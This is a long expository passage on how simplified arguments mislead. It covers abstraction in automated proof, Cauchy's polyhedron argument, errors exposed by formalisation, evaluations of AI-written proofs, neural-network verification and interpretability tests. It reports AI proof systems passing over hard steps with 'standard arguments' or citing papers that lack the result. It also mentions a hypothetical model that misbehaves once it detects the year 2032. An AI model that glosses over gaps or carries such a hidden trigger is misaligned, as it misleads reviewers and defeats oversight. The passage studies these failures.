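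This method is conservative, since an inconsistency in the last theory does not show whether the others are inconsistent. For example, dropping the arguments from the axiom "P(a) and not P(b)" causes a contradiction, but a milder abstraction that merges b with some third object c would have been safe. The method also does not prevent false proofs in consistent theories, such as the robot's plan.

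The remaining option is to watch for contradictions as they arise. A program that finds one can try a different abstraction or look for the missing detail that caused it. No program can do this reliably for every theory, because no general procedure can decide whether a theory is consistent. But a contradiction in an outline can help a reader. Someone who notices that lines 15 and 27 of the Gödel outline contradict each other has good reason to ask what "not d" stands for, which is the most important thing the outline omits.

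### What a simpler theory can rule out

Gelernter's geometry program could safely discard any subgoal that was false in its diagram. Similarly, with any TI abstraction, a goal that has no abstract proof has no ground proof and can be discarded. This inference remains valid even if the abstract theory is inconsistent, but it is then useless, because every goal has an abstract proof and none can be rejected.

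To use the inference, a program must be able to establish that there is no abstract proof. Autexier and Schürmann, in *Disproving False Conjectures*, therefore translate statements into a logic in which a program can always decide what is provable. Their translation splits a statement about several things into statements about each one, so that "Ann is taller than Bob", for example, becomes "Ann is taller and Bob is taller". They built the method into a system for verifying software, which uses a separate program, MONA, to decide what is provable.

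Their main example concerns trees that branch to the left and right. If we swap left and right throughout a tree and in a path through it, the new path should lead to the mirror image of the part that the old path led to. This is true, but the proof needs induction, which was not among the axioms. Autexier and Schürmann report that the translated claim is unprovable, so a prover can stop searching for a direct proof. When they split the claim into three cases according to how the path begins, as an induction would, the translation of each case was provable with a few extra lemmas, so the original cases were still worth attempting, though not yet proved.

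The test is often uninformative. For example, the facts that 2 is greater than 1 and that 1 is not greater than 2 become "2 is greater and 1 is greater" and "it is not the case that 1 is greater and 2 is greater". These contradict each other, so the test could not reject any conjecture in a theory that contained them.

More seriously, the translation is not always TI. "Every number is even or odd" implies that a + b is even or odd. Autexier and Schürmann translate a statement about a + b into statements about the separate numbers a and b, so the conclusion becomes "a and b are both even, or a and b are both odd". This does not follow, since a could be 1 and b could be 2. The test would therefore reject a conjecture that has a one-step proof, contrary to the theorem they give in support of the method. The tree example avoids this problem because none of its axioms contains "or" or "not". In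 general, we can trust a disproof by abstraction only if someone has correctly shown that the abstraction is TI.

Even a correct disproof may explain little. When MONA finds that a translated conjecture is unprovable, it can produce a counterexample, but only in the simpler logic. A software developer would need a counterexample to the original conjecture to see what was wrong with it, and Autexier and Schürmann left converting one into the other to future work.

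## Whether persuasive sketches are reliable

We learn that an abstract proof is false when we try to map it back to the ground theory and fail. Mathematicians seldom test ordinary proofs in a similar way, because they do not write out the full formal version. An error can therefore last as long as competent readers find the argument convincing, sometimes for decades.

### Cauchy's argument about polyhedra

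A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Euler proposed that V − E + F = 2 for every polyhedron, where V, E and F are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces. Augustin-Louis Cauchy gave an argument for this in the early nineteenth century. In *Proofs and Refutations* (1976), the philosopher Imre Lakatos imagines a class of very bright students who keep finding things wrong with it. Bundy, Jamnik and Fugard, in *What is a proof?*, use the same argument to study how errors escape notice. It has three steps, which we can follow on the cube:

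1. Remove one face and stretch the others flat. The sum is now 8 − 12 + 5 = 1, so we need to show that what remains always gives 1.
2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the sum does not change. For the cube it is 8 − 17 + 10 = 1.
3. Remove the triangles one by one. Each time we lose either one edge and one face, or two edges, one vertex and one face. The sum stays the same in both cases.

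At the end there is one triangle, and 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

Many people found this argument convincing, but it fails for a cube with a cubical hole inside it. Such a cube has twice as many vertices, edges and faces as an ordinary cube, so its sum is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. The argument fails at the first step, because removing a face lets us flatten the outer surface but leaves the inner surface closed.

In Lakatos's classroom, the students argue about whether the hollow cube is a polyhedron. It is one if a polyhedron is a solid whose surface consists of polygons, but not if a polyhedron is a single surface of polygons, because the hollow cube has two surfaces. Someone would have to settle this before starting a formal proof, since definitions are among its axioms, but Cauchy's argument seemed to work without a definition.

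The theorem fails even under the second definition. A square picture frame with mitred corners has only one surface, but its sum is 16 − 32 + 16 = 0.

Even for a cube, the third step works only if we remove the triangles in a suitable order. The flattened cube is a small square inside a larger one, with four faces between them. Suppose we remove the left and right faces, and then the small square. The top and bottom faces are now separate pieces, and the sum for the two together is 2. This is because removing the last triangle of the small square takes away two edges but no vertex, a case missing from the argument.

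### A program without its final check

Cauchy's argument is a procedure that we can apply to one polyhedron after another. Bundy and colleagues call such arguments schematic proofs. A schematic proof is a program that takes a case and produces a proof of it, with more steps for more complicated cases.

A simpler example is the theorem that the first n odd numbers add up to n². We can divide a four-by-four square of dots into a corner dot and three L-shapes of 3, 5 and 7 dots, so 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. Anyone who has seen this can do the same for a five-by-five square. Jamnik wrote a program called Diamond that takes proofs of this kind for two values of n and generalises them to a procedure that works for every n.

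The logical basis is the ω-rule, which lets us conclude that a claim holds for every whole number once we have proved it for 0, 1, 2 and so on. Nobody can write down infinitely many proofs, so the constructive version of the rule requires one program that can produce them all. To use it, we prove a few examples, generalise the proofs into a program, and then prove by induction that the program produces a correct proof in every case.

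Cauchy left out the last stage, the check. His procedure worked on familiar solids, and he trusted that it would work on the rest. To complete the check, he would have needed to restrict the theorem to polyhedra that we could inflate into a ball and whose faces have no holes, and to specify the order in which to remove the triangles. With these repairs, the argument is a proof and a good explanation. It also explains the hollow cube, whose two closed surfaces each contribute 2.

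One reason people skip the check is that a schematic proof can make a theorem feel obvious even when its inductive proof is hard. For example, rotating a list means moving its first item to the end. According to the rotate-length theorem, a list returns to its original order after as many rotations as it has items, so [a, b, c] becomes [b, c, a], then [c, a, b], then [a, b, c]. Most people agree with the theorem as soon as they understand it.

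Now let rot(n, l) be the result of rotating the list l n times, and let len(l) be its length. The theorem is rot(len(l), l) = l. In the step case of an induction, we assume that rot(len(t), t) = t and try to prove the theorem for h :: t, the list with h in front of t. After one rotation, the goal is

rot(len(t), t ++ (h :: nil)) = h :: t.

The hypothesis is about rotating t by itself, so it does not apply to t with h on the end. As with the two programs for reversing lists, one solution is to prove a more general statement, here rot(len(l), l ++ k) = k ++ l. This also requires lemmas about joining lists.

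Bundy and colleagues point out that people find the general theorem slightly harder to judge than the original. If people judged such claims by unconscious induction, the easier judgement would depend on the harder one. Bundy and colleagues suggest that people instead imagine a typical list and picture each item moving to the back once, until the original order is restored. When they asked people informally, the people described doing something like this.

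That is limited evidence, and they had not yet run the psychological experiments they proposed. But their account would explain why confidence is a poor guide to whether a procedure always works. Someone who has tried Cauchy's steps on a cube, a pyramid and a prism has the same kind of confidence as someone who has rotated a few lists, although only the list procedure works in every case.

### What referees check

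Bundy and colleagues also make the stronger claim that a proof whose error went unnoticed for years was probably never an abridged formal proof, because checking a formal proof should be routine even with many steps missing. If they are right, Azzouni's view that ordinary proofs indicate derivations faces a serious problem.

However, this assumes that somebody checked the steps. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard says in the magazine Plus that referees try to satisfy themselves that a paper's methods are strong enough to prove the main result, rather than going through it line by line. A referee who works like this may well be right about the theorem and still miss a false lemma.

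A mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) described a case of this sort. Someone had sent a counterexample to a lemma in one of the mathematician's papers. The main theorem of that part of the paper did not need the lemma, but both the referee and the person with the counterexample had missed a more basic mistake, an incorrect description of a definition on which all the later results relied. The mathematician believes the mistake is fixable but "highly fiddly".

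### Errors that formalisation has exposed

People who formalise a proof cannot skip steps, so they find errors that referees miss. Bundy and colleagues give two examples. Jacques Fleuriot found a mistake in how Newton handled infinitely small quantities in his proofs of Kepler's laws. Laura Meikle found that Hilbert, in his book on the foundations of geometry, sometimes relied on what the geometrical terms mean when he should have used only the axioms.

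More recent errors have also turned out to be repairable. Antoine Chambert-Loir found one in a 60-year-old proof while translating it for a computer, and Wheeler (2024) quotes *New Scientist*'s report that the repair was quick. QOSHE's *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026) describes how software from Axiom Math flagged an assumption that Robert Aumann had stated but not proved in a 1976 paper. The word "broken" in the title seems too strong. An economist who teaches the theorem asked his colleagues about the assumption, and they weren't worried because they thought Aumann knew it was true.

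The largest test so far is the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof, by about 100 mathematicians, runs to roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company formalised it in 24 days, using dozens of AI agents under human direction. Most of the problems were minor, such as typographical errors, mistakes in tables and missing conditions. There were 34 "noteworthy deviations" from the published record, or about one for every 440 pages.

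The most serious problem concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which mathematicians use to show that nothing is missing from the list of simple groups. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem's 1986 proof depended on an assertion that has counterexamples. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) names one, the group PSL₂(49), which has 58,800 elements. The theorem is true, but Axiom, working with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, had to prove a new theorem to fill the gap in the proof.

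An earlier gap was much larger and was not a routine omission. Mathematicians announced in 1983 that the classification was complete, but Huxiu notes that one part was still missing and that supplying it took a further 1,221 pages, published in 2004.

The classification and the other theorems above survived all of this. That is encouraging, but we can't infer an error rate for mathematics as a whole from it, because people choose to formalise important theorems that specialists have relied on for years, and a false one would probably have caused problems by then. We know much less about theorems that hardly anyone uses.

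### Proofs by AI systems

Machine-written proofs are easier to study because researchers can give several systems the same problems and send all the answers to experts. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, does this with research problems whose solutions nobody has published.

In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) collected 39 solutions from four systems for the project's second test. At least two specialists refereed each solution without knowing which system had produced it. They counted a gap as minor if they were so confident that a competent mathematician could fix it that they would not need to check the correction. Seven of the ten problems received at least one solution with no more than minor gaps.

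First Proof (2026) reported better results from a third test in October 2026. Each system had 24 hours to solve ten problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages. A wrong proof could lose marks, while a blank answer scored zero. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists the scores of all five systems, and First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) identifies the models they used.

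| System | Models it used | Correct, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | Several, including GPT-6 Astra | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra alone | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Siege declined to answer five of the problems, but two of the five proofs it submitted still did not count as correct. Every proof from Humanize had major errors. ProofCouncil did best, though its run cost $1,888, compared with $36 for GPT-6 Astra alone. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that a proof counted as "correct" in these figures may contain small errors that are easy to fix. The survey also warns against pooling the second and third tests, because both the problems and the scoring changed.

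Abouzaid and colleagues report that, according to the referees' comments on the second test, the systems tended to treat routine parts of an argument in meticulous detail and pass quickly over the most difficult steps. An expert who skips steps usually omits the routine ones and explains the difficult ones. Some solutions claimed that a key step followed from "standard arguments", or cited papers that did not contain the result in question.

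A flawed proof may also have few errors for a reader to find. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses 16 of the second-test solutions. The referees had found 24 errors in the 13 flawed ones, an average of fewer than two per proof. The researchers chose these solutions to test error-finding software, so 13 out of 16 is not a typical failure rate.

OpenAI's release of October 2026 suggests a much lower rate. The company published 722 manuscripts about 372 open problems and withdrew three within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two depended on it. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 14 more that needed repairs in the first few days, which they consider normal for research at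 the frontier.

Together these make up about 2 per cent of the manuscripts, but the figure is not comparable with First Proof's. It counts only the errors people found in those first days. OpenAI also published results on fewer than a tenth of the roughly 4,000 problems its model attempted, whereas First Proof chose its ten problems in advance.

Many of the manuscripts came with code for the proof assistant Lean, but the three that OpenAI withdrew did not. Even when there is code, a reader has to check what it proves. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that in about 38 of 290 cases, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. For a paper on Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, the code proves only one of the corollaries.

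Xena also shows how easy it is to get a formal statement wrong. We might try to state Fermat's last theorem by saying that aⁿ + bⁿ is never equal to cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. This statement is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include 0, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

### Machine graders

Expert referees are scarce, so researchers often use language models to grade proofs, but the models are not yet good enough to replace the experts. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system that entered the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. It submitted a proof for each of the six problems only after a panel of machine graders had accepted it. The system won a gold medal with 30 marks out of 42. The official graders gave full marks to four of the proofs but only one mark out of seven to each of the other two, which the machine graders had badly misjudged.

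*QEDBENCH* (2026) compared human and machine grading of university-level proofs and found that models sometimes identified fatal mistakes but still awarded generous partial credit. Human experts were stricter because they judged whether the argument as a whole still worked.

Human graders do not always agree. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in solutions to competition problems and had two experts mark each solution out of seven. The experts gave the same mark 58 per cent of the time and were within one mark of each other 85 per cent of the time. None of the 20 models in the study matched the experts' level of agreement.

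Judging whether someone could fill a gap is a separate skill, and some models have been poor at it. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) gave models 200 proofs with gaps, of which 193 were fillable. In some cases a model declared, with high confidence, that more than 150 of the fillable gaps were unfillable. When the models wrote their own proofs, the weaker ones often argued in a circle. Mistral's Magistral did so in 64 of 154 proofs, but GPT-5 did so in only one of 114. Both models are now old.

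### Unproved lemmas and repairable gaps

Robert Boyer and J Moore, who wrote the induction program that Bundy studied, refused to accept proofs that rest on unproved lemmas. In *A Computational Logic* (preface dated 1978), they described researchers who "verified" a program by working out what would make it correct, simplifying the result a little, and assuming it as an axiom. They called the free use of such assumptions "deplorable".

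Some researchers defended assuming lemmas without proof by saying that the lemmas were obvious. Boyer and Moore replied that many mistakes in programs come from false observations that seemed obvious, and that they had already seen proofs based on false lemmas. Others pointed out that mathematicians use lemmas too. Boyer and Moore agreed, but held that a proof is incomplete until its lemmas have been proved. They added that the assumed lemma was often very close to the main idea of the program, so assuming it amounted to "sweeping under the rug the hard and interesting inferences".

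Whether specialists can repair the gaps in a proof depends on where the gaps are. Experts usually omit steps that other experts would find routine, and later work gives them further chances to notice a mistake. The classification of finite simple groups supports the view that specialists can repair most of the gaps in one another's proofs, since none of the 34 deviations overturned the theorem. But the researchers whom Boyer and Moore criticised assumed the hard part, and AI systems have often done much the same by appealing to "standard arguments" at the most difficult step.

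The evidence on experts' proofs supports more confidence in a well-used theorem than in any particular written proof of it. For example, the 1986 argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem was wrong for forty years, although the theorem is true. A new result that few people have read does not warrant the same confidence, whoever wrote it.

A new machine-written proof has no such history, and its fluency is weak evidence that it is correct. In First Proof's latest test, the best system was right nine times out of ten and the worst was never right. Without a formal proof of the same statement, the reader needs to know which system wrote the argument and whether a specialist has examined it. The specialist would do well to start with the steps given in the least detail.

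## Whether simplified pictures of neural networks mislead

Nobody can examine a large neural network line by line, as a specialist can examine a doubtful proof. People who want to check or explain a network therefore usually work with something simpler, such as a smaller network or a short algorithm that the network supposedly follows. Engineers who verify networks choose simplifications that cannot lead to a false guarantee, but researchers who explain networks mostly use simplifications without this protection. Recent experiments show that these can mislead badly.

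### Simplifying in the safe direction

Suppose we want to prove that a network's output never exceeds 10. If we build a smaller network whose output is always at least as high as the original's, then proving that the smaller network's output never exceeds 10 proves the same for the original. This simplification is theorem-decreasing (TD), because any upper bound we prove for the smaller network's output also holds for the original's.

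Theorem provers could use theorem-increasing (TI) abstractions, which allow false proofs, because they then searched for the full proof. A verifier simplifies because the full proof would take too long, so the simple proof has to be reliable on its own. As a result, the verifier can't prove some true claims. For example, if the original network's output never exceeds 7 but the smaller network's sometimes reaches 12, the claim that the original never exceeds 10 is true, but the smaller network can't be used to prove it.

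One safe simplification replaces numbers with ranges. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. If x lies between 0 and 1, so does ReLU(x). Interval arithmetic computes the range of each quantity from the ranges of its inputs, layer by layer, up to the output. The resulting interval bounds always contain the true value and take little time to compute.

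However, interval arithmetic ignores how quantities are related. ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is always 0, but if ReLU(x) can be anything from 0 to 1, interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1, because it allows the first term to be 0 while the second is 1. Compact proofs gave loose bounds for much the same reason.

We can tighten the range by splitting the interval. If x lies between 0 and 0.5, the range shrinks to −0.5 to 0.5. If we divide the original interval into 100 equal pieces, the range for each piece is −0.01 to 0.01. But a network with ten inputs, each divided into 100 pieces, has 10²⁰ combinations to check.

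### Refining after a false alarm

In 2000 Edmund Clarke and colleagues published a method for recovering claims that a safe simplification has lost. They developed counterexample-guided abstraction refinement for checking hardware and software, and it works as follows:

1. Build a safe simplification of the system.
2. Try to prove the claim about the simple version. If this succeeds, the claim holds for the original too.
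3. If it fails, take a counterexample, which is an input for which the simple version violates the claim, and run the original on it.
4. If the original also violates the claim, the claim is false.
5. Otherwise the counterexample is spurious. Restore some of the detail whose absence caused it, and return to step 2.

Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, applied this method to networks by merging neurons, the units that make up each layer. A simplified version of one of their examples has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and three neurons whose values the network adds up:

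ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) + ReLU(4x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂).

We want to prove that the output never exceeds 10. To merge all three neurons, we take the largest weight any of them has for each input (4 for x₁ and −1 for x₂) and multiply the merged neuron's output by 3. The simple network is 3 × ReLU(4x₁ − x₂). Its output is never lower than the original's, because the inputs are never negative.

When x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, the simple network gives 12, which violates the claim. The original gives 1 + 4 + 2, or 7, for the same input, so the counterexample is spurious. Elboher and colleagues' rule for choosing which neuron to restore looks at how far each one's weights and value are from those of the merged neuron. Here it picks the first neuron, which has a value of 1 where the merged neuron has 4. Separating it gives

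ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) + 2 × ReLU(4x₁ − x₂),

which is never more than 9. We have now proved the claim with two neurons instead of three. If the claim had been that the output never exceeds 8, we would have had to restore all three.

Merging is safe only for neurons that affect the output in the same direction. If one neuron raises the output and another lowers it, a merged neuron with a higher value could give a lower output than the original network. Elboher and colleagues therefore first split each neuron into up to four copies, according to the signs of its outgoing weights and the direction of its effect. This can make the network four times as large before merging starts.

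They tested the method on 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 neurons between its inputs and outputs. When they began by merging as much as possible, the network they finally used to settle a claim had 268.8 neurons on average, including inputs and outputs, compared with 310 in the original. This 13 per cent reduction is useful because verification time can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, but it hardly makes the network easier to understand.

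By 2025 the strongest verification tools, which use more precise bounds than plain intervals, could prove claims about some image classifiers with millions of weights. These claims are usually narrow, for example that no slight change to one particular image alters its label. Large language models have thousands of times as many weights, and it is often hard even to state exactly what they should never do.

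Verification programs can also contain mistakes, so engineers would like them to produce proofs that a separate program can check. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes an "abstract proof" in two parts. One part proves the claim for the simple network, and the other proves that the claim carries over to the original. This is the closest counterpart to mapping an abstract proof back to the ground theory. The second part proves once that the gaps in the short proof are harmless, so they don't have to be filled. The proposal is preliminary and leaves evaluation for later work.

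### Testing whether a network follows an algorithm

Most accounts in mechanistic interpretability come with no guarantee that what holds for the simplified picture also holds for the network. Many describe only a circuit, a small part of the network that seems to produce the behaviour in question. Suppose a network's output is A + B, where A comes from the circuit and B from everything else. If B is 0 for every input a researcher tries, A will seem to be the whole output. But B might be large for some rare input, so a proof that A never exceeds 10 does not prove that the output never does.

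In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) developed a stricter test, causal abstraction. It checks whether the steps inside a network correspond to the steps of a simpler algorithm, as well as whether the answers agree.

Their first example is a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first works out x + y, stores the result in a certain group of neurons, and then adds z. To test this, we run the network on 4, 5 and 6 and record the values of those neurons. Then we run it on 1, 2 and 3, but set those neurons to the recorded values. If they store x + y, the network should add 9 and 3 and return 12. If they store only x, it should return 4 + 2 + 3, or 9.

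Geiger and colleagues call such a swap an interchange intervention. The usual score is the proportion of swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm does after the corresponding swap. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that is correct on all four of its possible inputs but scores only 81.25 per cent, because its answer differs from the algorithm's after 6 of the 32 possible swaps.

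Geiger and colleagues also applied the test to networks that classify how two sentences are logically related. One based on the language model BERT was right 88 per cent of the time and partly followed the algorithm used to label the sentences. A simpler network was right 46 per cent of the time and showed no sign of following it.

A network may also spread one quantity over several neurons, for example by storing a number as the sum of two neurons' values, p and q. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) extends the test to such cases by translating a layer's values into new numbers, swapping some of these for the numbers from another run, and translating back. Here the new numbers could be p + q and q − p. If p is 1 and q is 3, and the sum in the other run is 10, we change the sum to 10 and keep the difference of 2, which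 makes p 4 and q 6. A program searches for the translation that gives the best score.

This lets researchers apply the test much more widely, but it also gives them a lot of freedom. A high score might reflect how the network works, or only how extensively the program searched.

### Many accounts of one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues asked whether tests of this kind single out one explanation. They trained a network with two middle layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to examine every possible circuit.

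Eighty-five circuits in the network computed XOR perfectly on their own. They had an average of 536 different interpretations each in terms of logic gates, or more than 45,000 in total. Starting instead from two algorithms for XOR and searching the network for places that matched their steps gave 159 matches with perfect scores, including some for each algorithm.

A single neuron can have several interpretations. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, so its value is 0, 1 or 2. It computes OR if we count 1 and 2 as "true", and AND if we count only 2 as "true". The rest of the explanation then has to fit that choice, but in a network with many neurons there are often several ways to make it fit.

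Larger networks made the problem worse. When Méloux and colleagues widened the middle layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect match for an algorithm, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of interpretations. The researchers could not search larger networks completely, but they found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of one that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s.

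A theorem can have several explanatory proofs, and accepting one does not require rejecting the others. Some of the circuits may also be compatible, because a network can do the same calculation in two places. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even when they differ only in where they locate the same algorithm, which seems too strict for a network with spare capacity.

But unlike a proof, an account of a network usually claims to describe how the network actually produces its answers. If two different algorithms both get perfect scores, the score is not enough to support that claim for either. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning* (2026) points out that even if a network and an algorithm agree under all corresponding interventions, this may not show where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables.

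Méloux and colleagues mention a pragmatic reply, that we need only accounts that let us predict and control a network. This is reasonable as long as the rival accounts give the same predictions for the cases we care about. It is less reassuring for unfamiliar inputs, where accounts that fit the same tests may give different predictions.

### When the translation does the work

The freedom to choose a translation causes a more serious problem. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that performs the task if any reversible translation is allowed. The main assumptions are that each layer keeps enough information to identify the input and that each layer can be set to produce any possible answer. In effect, a complicated enough translation can recover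 the input from the layer, compute the algorithm's answer itself, and set the layer to values that make the network give that answer.

The experiments went further than the theorem, because some of the networks could not perform the task at all. The task was to complete sentences that introduce two people, one of whom then gives something to the other. After "Kristi gave it to", for example, the right answer is the other person's name. The proposed algorithm first works out the order of the names.

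With a complicated translation, this algorithm got a perfect score on language models whose weights were still random. One model learned the task only after about 3,000 steps, but the algorithm's score was nearly perfect throughout training. With linear translations, which only multiply values by fixed numbers and add them up, the score rose roughly in line with the model's ability. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to believe that the model stores the information linearly, but that they cannot formally justify the inference.

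A complicated translation scored low when it was tested on names that had not appeared while the program was searching for it, apparently because the search had fitted it to the names in the examples. Testing on new names was a useful check, because the translation did work on new sentences with familiar names, and an ordinary test on fresh examples would have missed the problem. Even when a perfect match exists in theory, it may be hard to use limited data to find one that also works on new cases.

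### Parasite features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Parasite Features* that linear translations can also mislead, even though restricting the search to them had looked like the obvious remedy. They imagine a language model that correctly writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. They then imagine adding a neuron that records whether the subject is male or female but has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything.

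Let g be the value of this neuron, −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman". Let n be a value that controls the verb, so that the model writes "is" when n is negative and "are" when n is positive. Both subjects are singular, so n is −1 for both. We can translate g and n into two new numbers, u = g and w = n − g. For "the man", u is −1 and w is 0. If we replace u with its value for "the woman", which is 1, and leave w unchanged, translating back gives g = 1 and n = w + g = 1, so the model writes "are".

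The swap makes it look as if the subject's gender controls the verb, but the model never uses g, and only the translation connects the two. Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature and found one for gender and verbs in a real language model, without adding a neuron.

Nobody would propose that account, so it does little harm. Their second example is more worrying because an interpretability benchmark had treated it as a plausible explanation. When we add 27 and 64, we carry a 1 from the units to the tens. If the model Llama 3.1 8B represents the carry separately, replacing it with the carry from 18 + 11, which is 0, should change the answer from 91 to 81.

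A slightly more flexible linear translation produced this effect, though rotations alone did not. The translation used two directions in the layer, each a particular combination of the layer's values. When Sutter and colleagues removed both directions from the model, its accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing two random directions left it at about 99.1 per cent. They could also make the supposed carry change the answer by amounts other than 10, which a real carry would not do.

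This is strong evidence that the model does not rely on those directions for addition, but it is not conclusive, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The model could still have a carry step elsewhere.

Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues had described a narrower version of this illusion in 2024. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that such an account can still be useful for predicting and controlling a network. It may be, but it would mislead someone who wants to know how Llama adds.

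### Repairs proposed in 2026

The swap test examines only the parts of a network that appear in the explanation. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that also disturbs the parts left out. If the explanation treats them as irrelevant, replacing their values with random noise should make no difference. In the A + B example, this would reveal that B can affect the output even if B had been 0 in every ordinary run.

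They compared more than thirty measures on ten systems whose correct explanations are known, including a simulated gas, a 1970s microprocessor and a network compiled from a written program. They built six pairs of correct and faulty explanations, with faults that ordinary behaviour would not reveal. The usual swap score detected two of the six faults. Their new measure, Causal Abstraction Error, detected all six, but only four when they left out the test with noise.

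Thirty random interventions were usually enough to expose a bad explanation, but more are needed as mistakes become rarer. An explanation that is wrong for one input in a million would take millions of tests to expose, so this method is as weak against rare failures as ordinary testing on samples. Méloux and colleagues also acknowledge that their measure cannot by itself rule out a translation designed to pass.

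In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two networks work in the same way without naming the algorithm either one uses. They make variants of each network that should preserve its method, then check whether the internal values of one network's variants resemble those of the other network as closely as those of their own.

One test used networks that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Some of these networks sort the list first, while others count how often each number appears. On a scale where 1 means indistinguishable, sorting networks scored an average of 0.43 against each other and 0.01 against counting networks. On a task that involves completing sentences with the right name, the language models GPT-2 and Pythia scored 0.13 against each other, compared with averages of 0.73 and 0.92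 within the two families.

If the method is reliable, researchers could explain a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one that works the same way. But Sun and Toneva made variants of the language models by altering parts that earlier circuit studies had judged irrelevant. Their results for those models therefore depend on the kind of account that Méloux and colleagues found to be far from unique.

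### How far the comparison with false proofs goes

A parasite feature is like a false proof, because everything works in the simplified picture but the original has no corresponding step. Unrestricted translations between a network and an algorithm are more like an inconsistent theory, which can prove anything. If the translation is free enough, every algorithm for the task gets a perfect score, so a perfect score is no evidence that the network uses a particular algorithm.

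We can say exactly what makes a proof false because the ground theory has a list of axioms and rules, but a network has no such list. We could treat its weights as axioms and derive its output for any input, but "the network follows this algorithm" would still not be a definite claim until we decided which translations to allow. Sutter and colleagues run into this difficulty when they define a parasite feature as one that joins two causally independent directions. They admit that independence is hard to define inside a network and offer conditions that should usually be sufficient.

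Claims about large networks also often have no full proof to map a simplified account back to. When we cannot fill the gaps in a false proof, that failure is evidence against it. But when we cannot turn an account of a network into a proof, the account may be wrong, or the proof may be too long.

However, we can run a network on any input and change any value inside it, so we can test an account much as scientists test a theory, by looking for a prediction it was not built to fit. Testing with unfamiliar names exposed the contrived translations, and removing two directions cast doubt on the account of how Llama carries. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the field in *Understanding AI from the Inside* and still consider it unclear whether current methods are enough to deal with the most serious failures. A test can only find a mistake on the inputs and interventions that somebody tries.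 A safe simplification covers them all, but so far only for narrow claims about much smaller networks.

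## Whether estimates can explain trained networks

Running a network on new inputs can expose a wrong explanation of how it works, but only if someone tries the right inputs. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. ARC, where Hilton works, wants to analyse a network's weights to estimate how often such failures happen, much as number theorists estimate the number of twin primes without listing them. ARC calls the result a mechanistic estimate. Its methods now work well for some networks with random weights but have had little success with trained networks, even tiny ones.

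### Competing with random samples

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) judges its estimates against random sampling, the ordinary method of running the network on random inputs and averaging the results. ARC's *Competing with sampling* proposes the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that, given a suitable explanation of a network, an algorithm can estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling can with the same amount of computation.

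In symbols, let M be a network with weights θ, and split its input into two parts, c and x. The principle is that for every type of network there is an estimator G, and for every θ there is an explanation π, no longer than a fixed multiple of the length of θ, such that for every ε > 0:

- G takes no longer than a fixed multiple of the time needed to run M on 1/ε² inputs.
- E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x(M(c, x))].
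- G is mechanistic.

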